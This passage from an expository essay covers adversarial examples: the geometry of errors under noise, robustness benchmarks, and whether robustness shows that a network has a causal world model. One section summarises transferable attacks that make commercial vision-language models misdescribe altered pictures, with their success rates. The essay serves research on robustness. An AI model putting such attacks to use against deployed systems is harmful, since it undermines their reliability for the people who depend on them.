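The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary. Suppose it labels a picture correctly, the boundary is at a distance d, and every point beyond the boundary is an error. Now add noise to each of the picture's n brightness values, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The label changes only if the noise moves the picture by more than d towards the boundary. The part of the noise that points in any one direction also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate under noise, μ, is therefore

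$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \quad \text{so} \quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using CIFAR-10 pictures, which have n = 3,072 dimensions. The noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy pictures wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, away. A typical noise vector has length σ√n, or about 5.54. So the classifier is right on 99% of the noisy pictures, yet a well-aimed change one twenty-fourth as long as the typical noise makes it fail. Spread evenly over all the brightness values, that change is about one step out of 255 in each.

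The noise does little damage because its length is spread over 3,072 directions, so it typically moves the picture by only 0.1 in any one of them. An attacker can put the whole change into one direction. In three dimensions, the nearest error would still be 0.23 away, but typical noise would be only 0.17 long, so an attacker would need a change longer than the noise to reach the error.

Making errors rarer moves the boundary away only slowly. The table uses the same formula and the same noise.

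| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length, as a multiple of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

### Boundaries of any shape

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this result to errors of any shape. Let E be the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let x be a picture with random noise added. If the noisy picture lands in E with probability μ, then for any distance ε,

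$$P\bigl(\text{distance from } x \text{ to } E \le \varepsilon\bigr) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting ε to −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance from the linear case, makes the right-hand side Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of all noisy pictures lie within that distance of an error. With the numbers above, that distance is 0.23, and at least 99% of noisy pictures lie within 0.47 of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible for a given error rate. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to have nearly all their probability close to any region that contains a fair share of it.

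The theorem applies to the noisy pictures, not to the clean picture they came from. A classifier could be wrong about every point more than 5.71 away from a certain clean picture and right about all the others. Noise of 0.1 per value moves the picture farther than 5.71 about 1% of the time, so this classifier has the same error rate as the linear one. Half of the noisy pictures are within about 0.17 of an error, but the clean picture is 5.71 away from one. Researchers therefore have to measure how close errors are to clean pictures.

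### Two concentric spheres

In the concentric-spheres task mentioned earlier, Gilmer and colleagues could define every correct answer exactly. Their network classified points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. The two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

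Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is near the equator, whichever point is the pole. On a sphere of radius 1, the share of the surface within 0.115 of the plane through the equator is 11.5% in three dimensions and about 99% in 500. A cap that covers 1% of the surface starts 0.98 above that plane in three dimensions but only 0.10 above it in 500, so in 500 dimensions most points are close to the cap.

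The mathematicians Tadeusz Figiel, Joram Lindenstrauss and Vitali Milman had proved in 1977 that a cap is the arrangement that keeps errors furthest away on average. Gilmer and colleagues used this result to show that, for an error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

whatever kind of model makes the errors. The error rate of their network was too low to measure, but at one error in ten million the limit would be about 0.23. For networks with measurable error rates, the distances were close to the limit, although the three designs they tried differed greatly in size and structure.

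One of these designs was simple enough to analyse completely. After a rotation of the axes, it computes the sum of α<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>² over the 500 coordinates z<sub>i</sub> and classifies a point as being on the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every possible point correctly only if every weight α<sub>i</sub> is between about 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, most of the weights ended up outside this range, yet it too made no errors on 20 million new points.

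A simplified case shows how wrong weights can give right answers. Suppose half the weights are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, so all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.8 and the answer is correct. An error requires more than three-quarters of the squared length to be in the second group, which happens to fewer than one random point in a quadrillion. But an attacker can produce this by rotating a typical point by 15 degrees, which moves it by only 0.26. Random sampling would almost never reveal such errors, and they would have almost no effect on an agent's average performance.

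Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still misclassify fewer than one in a billion points. Near-perfect average accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the rule that separates the spheres.

Gilmer and colleagues also started the simple network with correct weights and then trained it in the ordinary way. Its average loss on new points fell further, but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could again find errors with their attack. Training rewarded greater confidence on typical points, and the average loss did not keep the weights in the correct range.

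### What the geometry leaves open

The bound on the spheres links the distance of errors to their frequency, but it does not explain why a network makes any errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simple network on a constant supply of new points instead of a fixed set of one million, all its weights ended up in the correct range and it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that correctly classifies almost every natural and adversarial point using a modest amount of data.

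Other methods fail on the same data for different reasons. A point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.64 away from a point on the inner sphere but 1.84 away from another point on its own sphere. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point will therefore mislabel points on the outer sphere. The outcome depends on the learning method and the amount of data as well as the number of dimensions.

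Real data can also leave much more room between pictures and errors. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors by placing a boundary across the direction in which digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. Another boundary, across a direction in which digits vary little, gave an error rate of 0.01% but an average distance of 0.084. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits allows both boundaries, so it cannot explain why training produces a network with errors so much closer than necessary.

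The geometry also doesn't explain the relabelling experiments, in which a new network learned to classify natural pictures from adversarial changes. Engstrom and colleagues therefore treat concentration of measure as a possible source of bugs but not as the whole explanation. Concentration of measure can still explain why a small change is enough to cause an error, but which change works depends on the features the network has learned.

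The inequality also applies to people, provided they always give the same answer to the same picture. If such a person misreads 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, at least half of the copies are within 2.33σ of one they misread. People may make far fewer errors than networks at a given noise level, or their errors may be close by but hard to find, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answers. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, but qualify this by saying that, at the least, the changes that fool networks do not fool people.

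### Noise and attacks on photographs

Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear formula also holds for clean photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance they found was close to this, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy pictures. For an adversarially trained network, the errors were somewhat further away than the formula predicts.

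These networks' adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect from how often the networks err in noise. The formula is much less reliable for single pictures. At one noise level, a network mistook a photograph of a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. For that error rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

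Handwritten digits are an exception to the link between noise and attacks. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier, which resists small changes well. With noise of 0.3 per pixel, it classified only 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, which blacks out or otherwise corrupts random pixels, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The classifier seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding removes small changes, but a larger change can flip a pixel completely, so the classifier's decision boundary is far from flat.

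Training on noise does not eliminate the errors either. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of 0.15. It correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures, but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. They also found that several published defences for ImageNet did not improve accuracy on noisy pictures. Other researchers had already shown that these defences fail against better attacks. Testing with random noise takes much less computation than searching for the worst case, and it would have exposed these defences early.

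Small changes to an image can greatly reduce a network's accuracy even when no attacker chose them. Ford and colleagues tested a network on ImageNet pictures with severe noise, and it classified 57% of them correctly. On the published copies of the same test set, stored as compressed JPEG files, it scored 10%, although people can hardly see the traces that compression leaves. High accuracy under one kind of random disturbance therefore does not guarantee high accuracy under another.

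### Whether the two kinds of robustness rise together

If adversarial training moves errors further from the original image, it should also make them rarer when noise is added. Ford and colleagues found that it does, but that it lowers accuracy under some other kinds of corruption. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (up to 0.1) |
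|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, as in dim light | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

On the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

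Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern by splitting pictures into spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency patterns form large areas of light and dark, and fine, high-frequency patterns form edges and grain. Ordinary networks can use both. They reached 50% accuracy when trained on ImageNet pictures with only the finest patterns left, which people can barely see, and more than 30% when trained on pictures reduced to blobs of colour.

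Adversarial training makes a network rely more on broad patterns. This helps against noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect fine patterns, but hurts when fog or low contrast disturbs the broad ones. Reducing the contrast moves every brightness value towards the average, so the change has the same broad patterns as the picture itself. Halving the contrast moves a value 60 steps above the average by 30, far outside the usual limit of 8 in adversarial training.

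Yin and colleagues confirmed part of this account by adding noise made only of broad, low-frequency patterns. The ordinary network then had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. But frequency doesn't explain everything, because training a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog reduced its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, which trains networks on a varied set of altered pictures, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions, so a gain against one disturbance does not always require a loss against another.

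In a comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that adversarially trained networks are not generally robust, because adversarial training only makes them depend on different superficial patterns. This training can therefore harm real-world performance, as the results for contrast and for noise made of broad patterns suggest. In their view, adversarial examples are simply what a worst-case search finds in a model that copes badly with changed conditions, and researchers should test models on a much wider range of changes.

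Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small pixel changes are a tiny subset of the changes a model should withstand. They expected wider tests to reveal more non-robust features, which would support their view. They also pointed out that sensitivity to noise can come from features that do predict the label, though most researchers had treated it as a flaw that better models would lose. The two sides disagree more about emphasis than facts, and both would reject the inference that a model robust to attack is robust in general.

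The earlier model, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak clues, shows why neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. Suppose a shift makes the strong feature right only half the time but leaves the weak clues unchanged, as fog might hide an object's outline more than its texture.

| Condition | Classifier that uses only the strong feature | Most accurate classifier, which uses both |
|---|---|---|
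| Ordinary inputs | 95% | 99.2% |
| Attack on the weak clues | 95% | 9.8% |
| Shift that scrambles the strong feature | 50% | 94.7% |

The classifier that resists the attack has nothing to fall back on when the strong feature fails. The fragile classifier barely notices the loss.

Later results are mixed, as we would expect from this model. Adversarial training usually helped with corrupted versions of the medical images discussed earlier. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a benefit for bird recordings. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, found that an adversarially trained version of CLIP was less robust than the standard version on naturally difficult or misleading images.

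*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies training data in which a misleading cue usually agrees with the label (in 95% of cases, for example) and test data in which that agreement no longer holds. Earlier work described a trade-off between adversarial and distribution robustness, but this paper finds conditions under which adversarial perturbations improve performance after the shift. The effect of adversarial training seems to depend on whether the shift disturbs the features that training discourages or the ones the network still relies on. Neither a score under attack nor a score on a single set of shifted images is enough to determine which features the shift disturbs.

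### Robustness figures in 2026

Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2018, but no image classifier is close to solving even the standard test. The table gives RobustBench figures as of April 2026 for attacks that change each brightness value by up to 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes.

| Network | Untouched pictures | Under the strongest known attack |
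|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best network, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Best network, CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The best CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Under attack, it fails on about one image in four, even though it was trained to resist exactly this kind of attack and has to distinguish only ten classes.

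A better attack could still lower these scores. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the standard AutoAttack test and lists a different network as the most robust, at 75.3%. A stronger attack recorded in RobustBench reduced this network's score to 73.1%, which puts it in second place.

Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, 96 robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks did better, averaging 93.7%, but the best ordinary network scored 99.5%.

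Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, are also vulnerable. In a typical test, researchers alter a picture of one thing to make the model describe it as another. The attack succeeds if the model's description is similar enough to the intended one. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% over five commercial models (three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). The best earlier method averaged 45.2% on the same models, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. The pictures also had to be made using other models, because outsiders cannot compute gradients for commercial ones. An attacker with full access could probably do better.

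Newer models are not consistently safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. However, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models in a different test, where models judged whether a picture matched a text.

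The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a success. With a very strict similarity threshold, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports attack success rates of only 15.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3% against GPT-5.4, both in "thinking" mode. A strict threshold can miss many errors, because a model can misdescribe a picture without giving exactly the description the attacker wanted. For the same reason, these rates are not directly comparable with RobustBench scores, where any wrong label counts as a failure.

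Defences can help these models too. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) adapted LLaVA, an open model, by training it with altered pictures. As the change allowed in training rose from 4 to 16 steps, approaching the strength of the attack, the share of attacked pictures whose captions named the right object rose from 38.7% to 85.3%. Accuracy on questions about untouched pictures fell only from 100% to 98.3%, in a test with 300 photographs.

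## Whether the inference from robustness to a causal model survives

Adversarial examples count against the second premise of the inference, that a given system is robust. They show that a fooled system has no causal model only if a system with such a model could not be fooled in this way.

### An expert who fails and a novice who does not

The barometer example shows that it could. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact causal model of pressure, barometer and storm. Each morning the forecaster reads the barometer, predicts whether a storm will come, and scores 1 for a correct prediction. The best rule is to trust the barometer, which is right on 86% of days. Then a prankster fixes the dial at "low" and tells nobody. The forecaster now predicts a storm every day and is right on 18% of days. Predicting "no storm" every day would be right on 82%, so the forecaster's regret is 0.64. If someone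 had mentioned the prank, the forecaster could have worked out the better rule from the causal model and had no regret.

A novice who knows nothing about barometers and always predicts "no storm" does much better across these two conditions, with a regret of 0.04 on ordinary days and 0 during the prank. Ranking the two forecasters by their robustness to a few changes can therefore put them in the wrong order. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring low regret under every mixture of local interventions. In a season with low pressure on 90% of days, for instance, the novice's regret rises to 0.34.

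The converse theorem of Richens and Everitt does not supply the missing step. It shows that anyone with an accurate causal model can calculate a good policy for any shift, given a description of the shift, but a system that could do this calculation may not do it. A fooled system may have the wrong model, but it may also have the right model and not know about the shift, or know about the shift and plan badly.

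### Whether an attack is among the theorem's shifts

Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among their examples but don't work through a case. Their theorem covers local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable in the environment. Whether an attack fits this definition depends on what the attacker uses to choose the change and what counts as a variable.

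An attacker usually computes a perturbation from the picture, its true label and the network's parameters, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues note that some attacks use only two of these. A black-box attack doesn't use the parameters, and a universal attack doesn't use the picture, because it adds the same perturbation to every picture.

The parameters cause no difficulty, because they belong to the agent, not the environment, and once an attacker has fixed them, the attack is a rule that turns pictures into other pictures. The table applies the definition to three kinds of attack. Neither paper draws these conclusions.

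| Attack | The whole picture is one variable | Each pixel is a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | Local: every picture changes by a fixed rule | Local: every pixel moves by a fixed amount |
| PGD towards a fixed wrong label | Local: the change depends only on the picture | Not local: each pixel's change depends on the other pixels |
| PGD away from the true label | Not local: the change depends on the label | Not local, for both reasons |

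A random starting point turns the second attack into a mixture of local interventions, which the theorem also covers. The third attack nearly fits the definition if the attacker replaces the true label with the network's prediction for the unaltered picture. For the ordinary network of Crawford and colleagues, that prediction matches the true label on 94.1% of test pictures. In Richens and Everitt's example of supervised learning, the label causes the features, which are treated as a single variable, so the middle column is closer to what they had in mind.

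When the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, the theorem's condition covers the result of every attack, even one that is not itself a local intervention. In that case, a policy's expected utility depends only on how often each combination of values occurs. Mixtures of local interventions can produce any distribution of these combinations, including that of attacked pictures paired with their true labels.

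In the model with 10,000 weak clues, the attack moves each weak clue by 0.04 against the label, which reverses the sign of the clue's mean. This change is not local, because it uses the label. Multiplying every weak clue by −1 is local and produces exactly the same distribution. The two changes are very different for any single input, since a clue of 1.5 moves by 0.04 under the attack and by 3 under the multiplication. But every classifier has the same expected score under both, because the distributions are the same. The theorem does not depend on the size of a perturbation, which is central to the definition of an adversarial example.

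### Who moves last

The agent in the theorem knows the shift and can choose a policy to suit it. In the example with weak clues, an agent that knew about the attack would read the clues in reverse and be right 99.2% of the time, as often as before the attack. A classifier that keeps its old rule is right 9.8% of the time, so its regret is 0.894. Both may have started with the same knowledge of how the features relate to the label.

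An ordinary image classifier receives no description of a shift, so it applies the same policy under every shift. If that policy fails under attack, the classifier does not meet the theorem's condition. A system that can use such a description might fail an attack that comes without warning and still meet the condition, because the theorem assumes that the system is given the description.

A typical attack also reverses the order of events in the theorem, where the shift is fixed first and the agent then responds. The attacker computes the shift from the network's final parameters. Every resulting shift belongs to the theorem's family of shifts, but the network cannot respond to it.

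Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to work out for themselves which environment they are in. Suppose a robot may be in either of two buildings with identical-looking junctions, and should turn left in one and right in the other. They prove that a robot that does well in both buildings must arrive at the junction with different memories. The distance between the two distributions of memory contents, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, is at least

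$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

ε<sub>opt</sub> is the most value the robot may lose compared with the best policy, ρ is the lowest probability that any good policy has of reaching the junction, t<sub>i</sub> is the step at which the robot reaches it in building i, γ is the discount factor per step, and ε<sub>gap</sub> is the value lost by a wrong turn. If ε<sub>opt</sub> = 0.02, ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.99, ε<sub>gap</sub> = 0.5 and t<sub>i</sub> = 10 in each building, then each η is about 0.05 and the distance is at least 0.90.

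The proof requires an agent to distinguish two environments only when they call for different actions. The correct label for a picture of a frog is "frog" whether or not an attacker has altered it, so a classifier can succeed without detecting attacks. It only needs to distinguish altered frog pictures from pictures with other labels, but it sees one picture at a time, so it must do this from each picture alone.

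Yamin and colleagues also show that an observer could recover the environment's local dynamics from such an agent's memory, under the further assumption that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a set of additional test goals. An agent's doing well without being told which environment it is in is therefore evidence that it can tell certain environments apart, which is much less than having a causal model.

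### What regret hides

Richens and Everitt rescale utility to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier fails on a set of inputs, E, that makes up 0.1% of natural inputs. Even if every failure costs the full 1 and a better policy would avoid them all, these failures add only 0.001 to its regret. Under a shift σ, the same failures add up to

$$P_\sigma(E)$$

which is the probability that an input lands in E after the shift. If an attack steers nearly all inputs into E, regret approaches 1, although neither the classifier nor the set has changed.

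None of the papers on the theorems includes this calculation, but it is easy to do for real networks. The table uses Crawford and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255 on some share of the pictures, and assumes the best policy would label every picture correctly.

| Share of pictures attacked | Regret, ordinary training | Regret, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.059 | 0.122 |
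| 10% | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| 50% | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| 100% | 0.993 | 0.384 |

The ordinary network has lower regret when fewer than about 9% of the pictures are attacked. Which network is more robust, and whether either is robust enough, depends on which shifts they must handle.

The earlier task, where an agent guesses whether Y is 0 or 1, illustrates how little such regrets would reveal. If the permitted regret is 0.6 or more, the agent could guess 0 every time, and the observer would learn nothing about the true probability of 0.8. Even the best CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench has a regret of about 0.26 under attack. An agent with that regret in the guessing task could lead the observer to any estimate from 0.63 to 1.

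An agent can also have low regret despite poor accuracy under attack, because regret compares it with the best policy under the same shift. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, a faint lesion is the only sign of it, and an attacker erases every lesion. The best policy is then to call everyone healthy. A network that does so is wrong about every sick patient but has zero regret.

Blurred images are enough to refute the second premise for ordinary image classifiers, without adversarial examples. On Ford and colleagues' pictures blurred as if through frosted glass, the ordinary network scored 29 percentage points below the adversarially trained one. The best policy must do at least as well as the adversarially trained network, so the ordinary network has a regret of at least 0.29 under a shift that no attacker designed.

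A good classifier may have low average loss, even under a few natural shifts, but it does not have low regret under every mixture of local interventions. The inference fails for these classifiers because they meet no weaker condition that is known to guarantee a causal model.

### Complete failure on some goals

A weaker condition might still be enough in practice. Richens and colleagues tested this for their theorem about agents with many goals. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned about the environment from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, then planned for each goal they received. An algorithm estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

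The agents failed completely on some goals at every training length and goal depth, so they did not meet any useful version of the theorem's condition. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
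| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

As the goals grew deeper, the error fell by about half for the agents with the most training but hardly fell for those with the least. That is probably because deeper goals reveal an agent's own model more precisely, and the least-trained agents had poor models.

An agent can have a good model and still do far worse than the best possible. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.48, but the agent believes the probability is 0.52. Its goal is for the door to open on all of ten pulls or on none of them. The agent therefore aims for all ten, and its chance of success is 45% of the best possible. If the goal requires 600 pulls, its chance falls to about 10<sup>−21</sup> of the best possible. The agent's model is off by only 0.04 in both cases, but the effect of that error compounds with each pull.

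This is the best available evidence that a system can fail completely in the worst case and still have a recoverable model of the world. But the agents planned with a model they had learned explicitly, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from imperfect behaviour, not that an agent needs one to behave this way. The agents also always saw the true state, so the experiment didn't test the step that adversarial examples attack, where a system works out the state from what it sees before planning.

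### Certifying a model in pieces

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. The result covers deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal on which the agent exceeds that rate. The proof constructs this goal by repeating one at which the agent falls short, with a return to the starting state between attempts. If the agent's chance of success on one attempt is 95% of the best possible, its chance of succeeding on every attempt falls to less than half of the best possible after 14 attempts, and to less than 1% after 90.

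No imperfect agent of this kind can meet a uniform limit at every depth. The theorem of Richens and colleagues survives this result because it sets a maximum depth, but the deeper the goals, the fewer agents it describes. Lu and colleagues therefore give up on whole models and certify one transition at a time. For the lever and the door, their method has three steps:

1. For each number r from 0 to n − 1, ask the agent to make the door open either exactly r times in n pulls or exactly r + 1 times, and note which alternative it pursues.
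2. Calculate the range of probabilities for which all these choices would keep the agent's failure rate below a limit δ.
3. Certify the transition if its true probability lies in this range, and use the point where the agent's choice switches as the estimate.

If P is the true probability, the estimate for a certified transition has an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

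provided δ is below one half. With P = 0.8, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.0067. The formula from the earlier theorem gives 0.057 for the same values.

Lu and colleagues tested the method in another world with 20 states and 5 actions. With n = 100, the share of transitions that passed was 29.2% at a failure rate of 0.10 and 7.3% at 0.01. In a 625-cell maze, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent usually fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

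The small errors of certified transitions are less impressive than they look, because the method uses the true probability to decide what to certify and so excludes any transition with a large error. Suppose n = 100, δ = 0.10 and the agent's choice switches at r = 80. The estimate is then 0.797, and the transition passes only if the true probability is between 0.774 and 0.818. This is reasonable for an audit in a simulator, where the true probabilities are available, but it can't show how much an agent knows about a world where the examiners don't know them.

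Lu and colleagues make no claim about the transitions that fail. The agent may have a wrong model of those transitions or may have planned badly, and we can't tell which from its behaviour. The same caution applies to a fooled classifier. Lu and colleagues' agents planned with learned models and always saw the true state, so these results don't apply to attacks on perception. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the causal theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, but their algorithm relies on optimal policies, which a fooled agent doesn't have.

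### What each explanation would imply

How much a network's failure reveals about what it has learned depends on why it fails. Only the researchers who attribute adversarial examples to predictive features have tied their explanation closely to causal claims. The implications of the other explanations have to be inferred from the mechanisms they describe.

If attacks alter predictive features, they weaken the case for a causal model in a way that goes beyond the second premise. On the feature view, correlations are enough for a network to label new photographs well, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has some grasp of what produces them. In the model with weak clues, the rule that is right 99.2% of the time would be the same whether the label caused the clues or the clues caused the label, so a network could learn it without any information about which caused which.

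Zhang, Gong and colleagues blame adversarial vulnerability on spurious correlations. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) demonstrates this with artificial pictures in which shapes cause the label and blocks of colour are only correlated with it. Attacks on an ordinary network mainly altered the colours. When a network was trained to rely on causal features, attacks could fool it only by spoiling the shapes.

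In this dataset, the attacks showed which kind of feature each network depended on. The researchers knew which features were causal because they had made the pictures. In a photograph, an attack alone does not show whether a fragile texture comes from the animal or from something else.

Off-manifold artifacts would have nearly the opposite implication. Failures caused by weights that training never changed don't make the case for a causal model any stronger or weaker. The argument from the theorem still fails, however, because the theorem's family of shifts includes interventions that push inputs off the manifold. This explanation also doesn't account for errors on the manifold, such as the misclassified letters that Stutz and colleagues report.

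If features interfere with one another, a network could represent the right features but misread them. As with an agent that has a good model but plans badly, behaviour alone cannot show whether the representation or its use is at fault. Researchers could instead set the features inside the network directly, as in the Othello study, and check whether its answers change accordingly. If they did, this would show that the network uses those features, but not that it represents what causes them.

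Which implication applies depends partly on the size of the attack. For ordinary networks attacked at the standard 8/255, the feature view's implications matter most, because by Crawford and colleagues' measure, almost no successful PGD attacks of that size exploited quirks of a single network.

### How much a partial claim can say

A defender could make the weaker claim that a network has a partial causal model, covering the shifts it handles well. Richens and Everitt expect something like this to be true, and the guessing task shows what form it might take. Suppose an agent guesses optimally when the observer forces Y to be 0 with probability q, for any q up to 0.2. If the agent guesses 1 throughout this range, the observer never sees a switch. But guessing 1 is best at q = 0.2 only if the original probability that Y is 1 is at least 0.625. Robustness to a narrow range of shifts therefore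 gives a limit on the probability instead of an estimate.

The arrows in a causal graph are harder to recover than the probabilities. Suppose a third forecaster believes that a low barometer reading causes storms. In every season with low pressure on between 11% and 97% of days, the best rule is to predict a storm when the reading is low and no storm when it is high. The third forecaster and the expert both follow this rule, so neither has any regret. Their robustness across these seasons is no evidence about which of them has the correct causal model.

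A secret prank doesn't distinguish the expert from the third forecaster either, because both predict a storm every day and have a regret of 0.64. They differ only when someone tells them about the fixed dial. The expert then ignores it, while the third forecaster still expects a storm whenever it shows "low". An unannounced attack resembles the secret prank, so a network's failure under such an attack is weak evidence about whether it has the causal structure right. Success under natural shifts is weak evidence for the same reason.

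Adversarial training is the closest one can come to telling an image classifier about a shift in advance, since it shows the network many examples of the shift. The best CIFAR-10 network still fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures after such training. This is stronger evidence against a full causal model than an ordinary network's collapse, but it isn't decisive, because the attacker computes a new attack after training ends. The claim that a system has a partial causal model would need evidence from shifts that change one cause at a time and that the system is told about. For example, researchers could tell a vision-language model that someone has replaced the background of a photograph, then check whether it stops relying on the background and still uses the object's shape.

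## People and machines that are competent but can be fooled

The forecaster who had the right causal model but was fooled by a fixed barometer was an invented example. Real examples include people, who understand a great deal about causes and effects, and some game-playing programs, which have the exact rules of their game built in.

To act well, an agent has to work out the state of the world from its inputs (perception), predict what each action would lead to (the model), and choose an action by comparing those predictions (planning). Suppose one sailor misreads the barometer, another thinks that barometers cause storms, and a third expects the storm but never considers waiting a day. All three might sail into the same storm, but only the second has a wrong causal model of the weather.

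One can often find the fault by doing one of these steps for the agent. If it acts well once it is told the true state, its perception was at fault. If its predictions are wrong even when it knows the true state, its model is at fault. If it has the right state and the right predictions but still chooses badly, its planning is at fault, and more time to plan may help. This test is hard to apply to an ordinary image classifier, which turns pixels into a label in one pass and makes no separate predictions to check.

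### Altered pictures shown to people

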